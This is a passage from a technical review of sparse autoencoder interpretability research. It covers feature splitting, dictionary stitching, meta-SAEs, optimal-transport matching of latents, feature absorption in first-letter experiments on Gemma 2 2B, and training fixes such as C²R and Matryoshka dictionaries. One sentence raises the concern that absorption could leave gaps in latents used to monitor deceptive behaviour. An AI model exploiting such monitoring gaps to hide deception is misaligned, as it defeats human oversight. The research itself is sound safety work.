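4. Link each reconstruction latent to every old latent whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold. Then swap each linked group, removing the old latents and inserting the new ones.

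At the end of this process, the small dictionary has turned into the large one. The researchers did this with eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all trained with the same sparsity penalty.

| Dictionary size | Active latents per token | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
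| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The number of latents active on each token barely changes after the first few doublings of dictionary size, although the error continues to fall. We would expect more active latents if larger dictionaries only added missing features, and fewer if they only combined old latents into composites. The flat count suggests that both happen and their effects roughly cancel out.

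For the GPT-2 dictionaries, the threshold was 0.7. The researchers compared a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 1,536 and classed 657 of the larger dictionary's latents, or 43 per cent, as novel. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the larger dictionary's error is only 0.29 higher.

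The remaining 879 latents in the larger dictionary correspond to 768 in the smaller one, a net gain of 111. On these figures, about 86 per cent of the extra capacity went to novel latents and 14 per cent to finer versions of old ones.

Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain many of the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, compared with 57 per cent when the sizes differed.

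### What counts as novel

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.7 by looking at the data, but a short calculation suggests why it worked. Suppose a latent from the larger dictionary contributes a vector of length 1 on some input, and the small dictionary already reconstructs a share s of its squared length, leaving a squared error of 1 − s. Inserting the latent adds the whole vector, so the reconstruction includes the part that the small dictionary had supplied twice, and the squared error becomes s. This reduces the error only if s is less than one half. If that part comes from a single latent in the small dictionary, whose cosine similarity with the new one is c, then s is c² and the break-even point is c ≈ 0.71.

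The researchers repeated the experiment on two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and found that the best threshold was 0.4. If three old latents at right angles to one another contribute equally, the break-even point falls to 0.41, so the lower threshold may mean that several latents in the smaller Gemma dictionary were contributing together.

By this measure, a latent is novel if the small dictionary captures less than half of its contribution, so the small dictionary may already have represented the concept. Suppose a latent in the small dictionary merges four features at right angles, and a larger dictionary splits it into four latents. Each new latent has a similarity of only 0.5 with the old one, so stitching would count all four as novel. Even an equal two-way split gives a similarity of 0.71, which is barely enough to put the new latents in the reconstruction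 group. The 14 per cent figure therefore probably underestimates splitting.

Composites can also be misclassified as novel. A composite of three equally strong old latents at right angles has a similarity of 0.58 with each, which is below the threshold, even though the small dictionary can reconstruct it completely. Inserting such a latent should raise the error. When the researchers inserted each latent on its own, 628 of the 657 novel latents lowered the error and 29 raised it, so few of the novel latents can have been composites of this kind. The two groups clearly differ on average, but 281 of the 879 supposedly redundant reconstruction latents, about a third, also lowered the error.

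Swapping gives mixed evidence about whether the reconstruction latents are just sparser descriptions of the same information. Individual swaps generally raised the error and almost always reduced the number of active latents, as we would expect from the sparsity penalty. In the full sequence, however, swaps lowered the error on average. Inserting all 657 novel latents reduced it by almost 10 per cent, and the completed larger dictionary had an error 18 per cent below the original. Either a few swaps improved the reconstruction a lot, or the swaps removed double counting that the insertions had introduced.

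Some of the reconstruction latents were similar to several old latents, much like the links between Anthropic's dictionaries. Leask and colleagues suggest that these are interpolations or compositions of old latents. Interpolation seems more likely in most cases, given the similarity threshold of 0.7. No direction can have a similarity above 0.71 with two perpendicular directions at once, so if a new latent clearly exceeds the threshold with two old ones, those two must already have been similar to each other.

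### Taking latents apart

To look for composition directly, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four meta-latents from a learned set of 2,304.

The main example is a latent for Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE breaks it down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for rugby breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities, the last of which is harder to make sense of.

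The meta-SAE explains 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, far more than expected by chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would explain less than a tenth of a random vector. The unexplained 45 per cent corresponds to an angle of roughly 42 degrees between a typical latent and its reconstruction. A composite in the strict sense would have no remainder, but some of the remainder here may be specific to Einstein.

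The researchers tested whether the decompositions were interpretable by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73 per cent of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong answers described random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough. Similar options, such as Einstein and Max Planck, would have better tested whether the meta-latents together identify a specific latent. The meta-latents' descriptions were also based on the latents on which they were active, including the one being tested. This probably raised the score only a little, since the average meta-latent was active on about 85 latents.

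Comparing the meta-latents with smaller dictionaries gives stronger evidence. They closely resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 latents. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. So latents in a small dictionary can serve as partial building blocks for those in a large one.

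We should expect this if the sparsity penalty produces composites, but the true-features conjecture leads to much the same expectation. If a network has a dedicated Einstein feature in a cluster with other scientists, a small dictionary and a meta-SAE with a short list will each use one direction for what the scientists share. Finding shared parts therefore doesn't show that the network builds its Einstein representation from them. Showing that would require intervening on the network, as with the latent for "the" in physics.

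### Does any size give canonical units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller parts). They conclude that no single dictionary size gives such a set. Small dictionaries are incomplete because they lack the novel latents, and large ones aren't atomic because their latents decompose.

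The case for incompleteness is strong for the dictionaries they tested. Even if some of the novel latents are the results of splits, they improve the reconstruction, so the small dictionary was missing something. But this can't show that every possible dictionary is incomplete. The error still fell by 6 per cent when the dictionary grew from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, compared with 18 per cent for the first doubling. Templeton and colleagues found gaps at 34 million latents and thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of the full set of features. Someone who believes in the true-features conjecture can reply that all the dictionaries so far have been too small.

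The case against atomicity is weaker. A meta-SAE is itself a sparse autoencoder, and the researchers had to choose its dictionary size and sparsity setting. If sparse autoencoders don't find atomic units in activations, there is little reason to trust them to find atomic units in other dictionaries. A meta-SAE with more meta-latents might well have left the Einstein latent whole, and one with fewer might have split it into different parts. The decomposition shows that the latents can be described in terms of more general ones, but this doesn't establish that they have parts.

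Together, though, the results cast doubt on the hope that enlarging a dictionary will eventually reveal the right units. A more complete dictionary needs more latents, and under a sparsity penalty some of the extra latents are liable to become composites. Dorrell's theoretical analysis of optimal dictionaries leads to a similar conclusion. But this conflict between completeness and avoiding composites comes from the training objective, so it is little evidence about whether the network has a definite set of features. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

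They advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and their other measurements support this. When they tried to predict properties of texts, such as the sentiment of a product review, from a single latent, no one size was consistently best across eight datasets. They also measured how well removing up to 50 latents erased one concept while leaving others intact. Scores generally fell as dictionaries grew, though not steadily. Splitting would help explain the decline, because when a concept is spread over more latents, a fixed number of them covers less of it.

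### Measuring a split in shares

Stitching makes a yes-or-no decision about each latent based on a comparison of directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, show that this can give a very different result from comparing when latents fire. For example, two latents can write in the same direction, with a similarity of 1, but never be active together because one fires only when a quantity is small and the other only when it is large. Two latents can also always fire together with equal strength but have directions at right angles. Both arrangements can reconstruct the activations perfectly.

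Latents with nearly the same direction can have opposite effects on the network's output if later layers respond only to the small part in which the directions differ. Split latents usually share a large part of their directions, but this doesn't guarantee that they affect the output similarly.

Leask and colleagues found that similarity of direction and similarity of activation agreed closely in GPT-2 above about 0.5. This agreement doesn't help with the broad splits that stitching is likely to miss, because their similarities can be 0.5 or lower.

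Suvorikova and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with optimal transport, a mathematical method for working out the cheapest way to move one distribution of mass onto another. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy, where energy is the average squared activation. Call these shares aⱼ in one dictionary and bₖ in the other. A transport plan is a table of amounts Pⱼₖ moved from latent j to latent k, in which every row adds up to aⱼ and every column to bₖ. The best plan makes the total cost as small as possible:

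total cost = Σ Pⱼₖ × 2(1 − ρⱼₖ)

ρⱼₖ = average of fⱼgₖ / √(average of fⱼ² × average of gₖ²)

Here fⱼ and gₖ are the two latents' activations, so ρ is 1 if they always fire in proportion to each other and 0 if they never fire together. In practice, the researchers add a small term that spreads the mass out, which makes the plan unique and easier to compute.

Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a larger dictionary replaces it with three latents that fire with the same strength on 50, 25 and 25 of those tokens. Their activation similarities with the old latent are 0.71, 0.5 and 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, only the first would count as a match, and the split would look like a slightly changed copy of the old latent. The transport plan instead sends 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the old latent's mass to the three successors. In any such split, a successor with a share q of the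 energy has a similarity of √q, so a cut-off of 0.7 misses every successor with less than 49 per cent. An equal split into eleven, like the one for San Francisco, would give similarities of 0.30.

Shares also multiply over several steps. If a latent sends half its mass to a successor, and that successor later sends half of its mass to another, a direct comparison of the smallest and largest dictionaries gives a share of one quarter. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this for ideal splits without the spreading term. Similarities of direction don't multiply in this way. Two steps with a similarity of 0.75 each would both pass Leask and colleagues' threshold, but the similarity between the first latent and the last could be as low as 0.125.

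The method can also represent partial changes. If a general latent stops firing on cases that hold a fifth of its energy, a more specific latent may fire on them instead. The ideal plan then sends 80 per cent of the general latent's mass to its reduced version and 20 per cent to the specific latent. Stitching would have to classify the general latent as either matched or unmatched.

Novel latents are harder for transport to handle. Because the masses in each dictionary add up to 1, a latent for a concept that the small dictionary lacked must still receive mass from that dictionary. If such latents hold 20 per cent of the large dictionary's energy, 20 per cent of the small dictionary's mass must go to them, however poor the match. These transfers would have a high transport cost, which gives a way to identify them, but counting how many latents receive mass from each old one would overstate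 how common splitting is. A version of transport in which the totals needn't match could reduce the problem, and the paper extends one of its stability results to that case.

The experiments so far compare only dictionaries of the same size trained from different random starting points. In five dictionaries of 64 latents, trained on a tiny language model for children's stories, about 1 per cent of latents had a match by direction and about 30 per cent had one by activation, using a cut-off of 0.7 for both. Leask and colleagues had found matches by direction for 94 per cent of latents in their same-size comparison. The toy dictionaries are unusual, since a quarter of their latents are active on every token, but the contrast shows that a stitching result needs a same-size comparison alongside it. The 0.7 rule, applied to directions, would class nearly every latent in the toy dictionaries as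 novel, even though the dictionaries are all the same size.

Even dictionaries of equal size can contain what looks like part of a split. Two latents from different training runs both respond to words such as "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, nearly 99 per cent of the first latent's mass goes to the second, but this makes up only 55 per cent of what the second receives, so the first is roughly a part of the second. The shares depend on the text used for the comparison. In 91 of 120 tests on the toy model, they differed significantly between stories about families and stories about animals.

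The spreading term also complicates counting splits this way. When a dictionary is compared with itself, all of each latent's mass should return to that latent. At the setting Suvorikova and colleagues used for their larger models, about 80 per cent of the mass returned in GPT-2, but less than 30 per cent did in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The rest spread to other latents, so most of the apparent splitting in a Pythia comparison could come from the method. A count of splits between a small and a large dictionary would need to subtract this effect, and they have not yet made such a count.

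## The first-letter experiments: general latents with gaps

Comparing two dictionaries can show that their latents differ, but not which ones are right, because nobody has a list of the network's features to check them against. David Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a property with known correct values, the first letter of a word. Their paper, *A is for Absorption*, appeared in September 2024, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS selected it for an oral presentation in 2025. They found that a latent for a general property often fails to fire on particular words that have it.

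### Spelling as a test

A language model receives each token as a single unit, not as letters, so it has to learn spelling during training. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, which is good at naming first letters. Each prompt contained some worked examples, such as T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", followed by another word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to name. The researchers recorded the activations on the token " dog", where the model must retrieve the D.

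Words and their first letters also form a hierarchy, in which a child feature occurs only when its parent does. The word "short" always begins with S, but most tokens that begin with S are other words.

For comparison, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples. A probe has a single direction in activation space and gives a positive result if the activation vector points far enough along it. They tested the probes on the 20 per cent of tokens held back from training.

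They then used the dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for every layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually, one or two latents were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest.

Each latent was scored on its precision (P), the share of the tokens it fires on that begin with the right letter, and its recall (R), the share of tokens beginning with that letter on which it fires. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), combines the two. No dictionary's latents matched the probes. The letter latents had high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with many. The best average scores came at about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the network and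 50 to 100 in the second, but the best setting varied by letter.

### Splits that a probe can find

Low recall could mean that a letter's feature has split. In one first-layer dictionary, one latent fires on tokens beginning with a lower-case l and another on tokens beginning with a capital L. Each misses roughly the tokens that the other fires on, so together they cover the letter.

Chanin and colleagues looked for such cases with k-sparse probing, which trains a probe on only k latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those. If going from k to k + 1 latents raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the extra latent as part of a split. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, the second latent made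 almost no difference. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

This test checks whether a property is spread over several latents within one dictionary. Feature splitting originally meant that the property had a single latent in a smaller dictionary, which the test doesn't establish. The test also misses very narrow latents. Suppose a letter latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.7, for an F1 of 0.824. Adding a latent for one word that makes up 0.2 per cent of the letter's tokens raises F1 by about 0.001, so a letter latent could miss many words that have their own latents without the test detecting a split.

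### "Short" and the S latent

In a dictionary of 16,000 latents for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on other S words in the researchers' sample prompt but not on " short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the network can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on " short" instead, and also on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

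On " short", latent 1085 adds about as much along the S probe's direction as the main S latent would have, even though it looks like a latent for a word, not for spelling. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it is about five times as active on " short" as the S latent usually is.

To test whether the network uses this contribution, the researchers ablated individual latents, setting each one's activation to zero. They left the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place so that only the chosen latent changed. They then measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the probe and repeated the ablation,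 the effect disappeared. The network therefore gets the S in "short" from the part of this latent that points along the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption, because the latent for the word has absorbed the direction for the letter.

### Measuring absorption

To measure how common this is, they went through the following steps for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latent, or several if the letter has split.
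2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate which latent's ablation would do most damage to the network's answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if that latent's direction has a similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that begin with the letter and are correctly classified by the probe. When more than 200 tokens passed the second step, the researchers estimated the number of absorbed tokens from a random sample of 200.

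The absorption rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries, with averages of up to about 0.35, according to Shi and colleagues. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The researchers also trained their own autoencoders on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption there too, both in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty and in those that keep only the k largest activations.

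The thresholds are hand-picked, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the method counts a token wrongly. The similarity threshold is loose. In a space of about 2,300 dimensions, like Gemma 2 2B's, roughly one random direction in nine has a similarity above 0.025 with any given probe. The researchers describe this threshold as a low-compute filter and rely mainly on the ablation. By contrast, latent 1085's similarity of 0.12 is nearly six standard deviations above chance.

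In other ways the measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses cases where a main latent fires weakly rather than not at all, and cases where several narrow latents share the letter's direction. It also stops working at around layer 18, because the network has by then moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablations on the word no longer affect the answer.

### Why the general latent falls silent

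The sparsity penalty is enough to explain these gaps, for the same reason that it turns off the "dog" latent on labradors in Dorrell's example. How much absorption reduces the penalty depends on how often the child feature occurs. Suppose the parent has direction (1, 0) and the child has direction (0, 1). The parent occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs and with the child on another 10 per cent. A faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. After absorption, the child's latent points along (1, 1)/√2, and the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present.

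| Features present | Share of inputs | L1, faithful latents | L1, after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| parent and child | 10% | 2 | 1.41 |
| average | | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss. The average number of active latents also falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

This needs no spare latent, unlike a composite of independent features, because the child never occurs alone and so its latent is free to change direction. The saving is also larger, at 0.059. If the two features had the same overall frequencies, 30 and 10 per cent, but were independent, they would occur together on 3 per cent of inputs, and a composite would save only 0.018.

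Training can reach this solution gradually. Let δ be the share of the parent's contribution that the child's latent has taken over. When both features are present, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 − δ and the child's has √(1 + δ²), so together they incur a penalty of

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

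The proof in *A is for Absorption* uses the same construction but lets the child's direction be longer than 1, which lowers the average penalty from 0.34 to 0.3. Shi and colleagues point out that a proof about this one family of dictionaries doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's later theory supplies much of what is missing by showing that an optimal dictionary can't contain both faithful latents.

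### Absorption in toy models

When the researchers first reported the gaps, they had only a hypothesis about the cause. If it was right, absorption should appear in artificial data with a hierarchy of features and disappear without one. They tested this with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and a dictionary of four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's latent did not activate when the child was present. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

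With four features in 50 dimensions there is no superposition, so absorption needs a hierarchy and a preference for few active latents, but not superposition. The same pattern appeared when the researchers put ten features into nine dimensions, which forced the directions to overlap slightly. Absorption also appeared without an L1 penalty, in an autoencoder that instead fixed the average number of active latents. In that autoencoder, turning off the parent's latent leaves room for another latent to improve the reconstruction.

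Real features vary in strength, but an absorbing latent can only add the parent and child in a fixed ratio. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary around 1, absorption was partial. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.27 and the parent's latent had 0.22, which fits the child's latent supplying 0.78 of the parent and the parent's latent adding the rest. The parent's latent supplied 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9 and was inactive when it was 0.75. A latent like the parent's can therefore be inactive on one use of a word and weakly active on another, even though the property it represents is present both times.

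The co-occurrence doesn't have to be perfect either. In one experiment, the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time. With a weak penalty, the parent's latent still fired when both were present, at about 0.6 of its normal strength. With a penalty four times as large, it stopped firing in those cases, and the child's latent fired at 0.70 when the child was alone. If that latent's direction was midway between the two features, as its activation of 1.40 on both together suggests, the reconstruction contained about half of each, although the parent was absent. Absorption can therefore add a general property to the reconstruction when the property is absent, as well as stop the general latent from firing when it is present.

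In the toy models, the researchers also prevented absorption by tying the weights, so that each latent uses the same direction to detect its feature and to reconstruct it. Absorption requires these directions to differ, because the parent's latent has to detect "parent without child", with weights such as (1, −1), but still add (1, 0) to the reconstruction. If it also used the direction (1, −1)/√2 for reconstruction, it would rebuild the parent alone as (0.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 0).

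With tied weights, the toy autoencoders recovered every feature, even with ten features in nine dimensions. Reconstruction was no longer perfect in that version. The researchers hadn't tried tied weights on a language model. Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 autoencoders already had them, so such dictionaries might contain less absorption, but would probably also reconstruct activations less accurately.

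### What the gaps mean for splitting

Before this work, splitting seemed mostly harmless, because if a latent for L becomes one for capital L and one for lower-case l, each new latent still has a simple description, and someone who wants the whole letter can use both. With absorption, the general latent stays in the dictionary and looks the same, but it no longer fires on every word that fits its description. An accurate description of latent 6510 would be "starts with S, except for 'short' and an unknown number of other words".

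Researchers usually describe a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510 these all begin with S, so they don't show that it fails to fire on "short". Researchers can find the words it misses only by checking it against a list of everything that begins with S. Bricken and colleagues found similar gaps in 2023 in their latents for base64 and Arabic script, but they couldn't measure how common the gaps were without a list of correct answers.

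The gaps are likely to get worse as dictionaries grow, since a larger dictionary has latents for more individual words, and each of these can take over some of a general latent's cases. Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts get their own latents first. If absorption follows the same order, a general latent should lose its most common cases first. Chanin and colleagues worried about latents for bias or deceptive behaviour, where a monitoring system might rely on the latent firing whenever it should. They also expected explanations of a network's behaviour to need many more latents than the latents' descriptions suggest, because each absorbed case adds another.

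Absorption may also explain why editing the network through its letter latents worked unevenly. The researchers set the latent for a token's true first letter to zero and activated the latent for another letter, to test whether the network would output the new letter. In the best dictionaries, for layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Editing worked better in the dictionaries of 16,000 latents than in those of 65,000. If the main latent is already inactive on a word, setting it to zero changes nothing, and the absorbed direction still supplies the original letter.

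Absorption weakens the case for reading finer latents as finer features of the network. The latent for "short" is more specific than the one for S, but on this task the network uses it partly for a direction shared with other S words. The larger dictionary hides some of what these words have in common. The researchers suggest that the mismatch between detecting and reconstructing directions could help recover hierarchies of general and specific features, although a mismatch might also have other causes.

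### When one general latent is cheaper

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, try to predict when a dictionary should represent a family of features by its parent alone. Their example is fruit, with apple, banana and pear as children. Each child adds the parent's direction v, of length 1, plus a part of its own, αrᵢ, where the rᵢ have length 1 and lie at right angles to v and to each other. If k children are present, the activation vector is

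x = kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ)

The loss is the squared error plus λ for every active latent. With a latent for each child, the error is zero and the loss is λk. With only one latent for the parent, the error is α²k and the loss is α²k + λ. The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1 when two children are present and 0.625 when five are. With only one child present, the single latent never gives a lower loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents and it leaves out the child's own part.

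The paper calls the single-latent solution absorption, but it works in the opposite direction to what happened with "short". The specific latents disappear and the general one remains, whereas in the first-letter experiments the specific latent remains and the general one has a gap. An appendix to the paper distinguishes the two and says that the threshold doesn't predict the gaps. The threshold couldn't apply to first letters anyway, since a token is only one word, so k is 1.

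The formula is relevant to splitting because it gives the sparsity penalty below which separate latents for a family give a lower training loss than a single broad one. It implies that a stronger penalty should merge families whose members often occur together. For features that exclude each other, like capital and lower-case L, narrow latents don't increase the number of active latents, so even a strong penalty doesn't favor merging them.

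The evidence for the formula is mixed. In artificial data, the point at which the single latent began to give the lower loss was within 15 per cent of the predicted value in all 30 settings. But this test compares the same two losses that the authors used to derive the formula, so it mostly checks their arithmetic and the use of a typical value for k. Trained autoencoders are a better test, and they switched at about the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had families of 16, they kept the parent's latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

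To test a real network, the authors used Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. In their first test, they preregistered the prediction that families with a higher threshold would collapse into a single latent less often, and they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41. They traced the failure to family size, which had distorted their measure, and developed a new measure that compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent and the children. With family size held constant, the new measure correlated negatively with the threshold in two layers, as predicted.

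That was accommodation, since the authors chose the new measure after seeing the data and chose a different version for each layer. They then fixed both versions and applied them to families they hadn't used before. The correlations were −0.605 for 75 families in layer 6 and −0.914 for 41 families in layer 11, and groups of unrelated nouns didn't reproduce them. This second test is a forecast, though a narrower one than the first. It concerns the directions in the dictionary, not when the latents fire, and so far it covers only one small model.

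### Training against absorption

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to remove absorption by changing the training loss. Their sparsity penalty depends on how active each latent is over a whole batch of inputs, whereas an ordinary one treats each input separately. For each latent, they find the other latent with the most similar direction, add the L2 norms (square root of the sum of squares) of the two latents' activations over the batch, and multiply the sum by the squared cosine similarity between the two directions.

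In the parent and child example, a batch of 100 inputs would contain 20 with the parent alone and 10 with both. The faithful latents have lengths of √30 and √10, which add up to 8.64. After absorption, both lengths are √20, and the sum is 8.94. The sum therefore slightly favours the faithful dictionary, whereas the L1 penalty favours the absorbing one, at 34 compared with 40. The similarity weight makes a much bigger difference, because it is 0 for the faithful latents, which are at right angles, and 0.5 after absorption.

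Without that weight, the new penalty could encourage partial absorption. In this example, the sum of the two lengths is smallest, at 8.26, when the child's latent has absorbed 41 per cent of the parent's contribution, so penalising the sum alone would discourage absorption only beyond that point. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers only pairs of latents beyond the corresponding point. In a trained dictionary, 88.1 per cent of the absorbing pairs were beyond it.

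The main experiments used dictionaries of 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 100 active per token. The table gives averages over five training runs. The reconstruction score measures how closely the network's output matches the original when reconstructions replace its activations, with 1 meaning no change.

| Training method | Absorption rate | Main latents per letter | Reconstruction score |
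|---|---|---|---|
| standard (Batch TopK) | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| penalty on similar directions (OrtSAE) | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |
| nested (Matryoshka) | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |

C²R reduces absorption by about two-thirds without making reconstruction worse. It's less clear that C²R improves on OrtSAE, which also penalises similar directions, because the two methods' confidence intervals for absorption overlap. In the paper's own figures, nested dictionaries have the least absorption and slightly worse reconstruction, although its text describes C²R as having the lowest absorption in this comparison.

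Even the standard dictionaries average only 1.10 main latents per letter, or two to three extra for the whole alphabet, yet absorption occurs on 19 per cent of tokens. Clean splits like the one between capital and lower-case L are unusual on this task, and most of the loss of coverage comes from narrow latents that the k-sparse test doesn't count.

The rate also depends heavily on the network. In a layer of Llama-3-8B, C²R reduced it from 0.147 to 0.041, but in a layer of Qwen3-8B the standard dictionary's rate was already 0.007. Absorption may occur in every dictionary tested, but it may not always be common enough to matter.

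A lower absorption rate doesn't guarantee a more accurate dictionary. C²R and OrtSAE both push latents towards right angles with each other, which helps if the network's features are nearly at right angles too. If features come in clusters with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the same pressure would move latents away from the features they should match. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their method's latents did work better than standard ones in two tests that remove latents to change a classifier's behaviour, but not as well as those of nested dictionaries.

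### What the probe leaves open

All these absorption rates depend on treating the probe as correct. A probe finds a direction that separates S words from other words, but this doesn't show that the network has a single feature for beginning with S. It might have separate features for capital and lower-case S. Or each word might have its own feature, and those for S words might share a component because the network has to give the same answer for all of them when spelling. In that case latent 1085 could accurately represent the network's feature for "short", and the S latent would just cover the words that have no latent of their own.

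The ablation is consistent with both possibilities, because it shows only that the network gets the S in "short" from a direction that "short" shares with other words. The probes also work on words they weren't trained on, so the shared direction can't be an accident of particular words. Whether the direction counts as a feature in its own right depends partly on whether the network ever uses it separately from the words, and first-letter prompts test only one such use.

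First letters are also an unusually strict hierarchy, because a given word always starts with the same letter. Many broader concepts have less clear membership, and the toy models suggest that absorption would be partial for them, at least when the penalty is weak. Absorption would also be harder to measure for these concepts, because researchers would first have to decide which cases the general latent should cover.

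## Nested dictionaries: changing the training objective

If the training loss causes general latents to develop gaps and break into fragments, a different loss should reduce both problems. Two groups tried this independently in December 2024, about a week apart, and gave their methods the same name. Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used a small language model trained on children's stories. Bart Bussmann and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, the model in most of the first-letter experiments. The two groups then collaborated on *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML and reports the fullest set of results.

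### Making the first latents work alone

The ordinary loss measures only the reconstruction from all the latents together, so their order makes no difference. A nested dictionary, named after Russian dolls that fit inside one another, has an order. Its first m latents must also reconstruct the activation vector without help from the rest:

x̂ₘ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The loss adds up the errors for several values of m, the largest of which is the full dictionary size n:

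loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first latents contribute to every error term, while the last ones contribute only to the term for the full dictionary. Training therefore tends to produce early latents that remove a lot of error across many inputs.

Nabeshima used ten prefix sizes in each training step (the full dictionary plus nine sizes drawn at random from a distribution that favours short prefixes). Bussmann and colleagues fixed five sizes in advance: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They also tried random sizes, which gave similar or slightly worse results.

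The parent and child from the absorption example show what the extra terms do. The parent, with direction (1, 0), occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs and with the child, (0, 1), on another 10 per cent. Suppose the inner dictionary holds only the parent's latent and the full dictionary holds both latents.

| | Faithful latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| average error, inner dictionary | 0.10 | 0.20 |
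| average error, full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| average L1 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

When both features are present, the faithful inner dictionary reconstructs (1, 0) and misses only the child, for a squared error of 1. After absorption, the parent's latent is inactive on those inputs, so the inner dictionary misses both features and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 0.1 to the reconstruction loss and reduces the sparsity penalty by about 0.059λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. With λ = 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the increase is 17 times the reduction. Some versions of the loss apply the sparsity penalty again at every prefix. The inactive latent then reduces the inner dictionary's penalty by a further 0.1λ, and the threshold falls to about 0.63.

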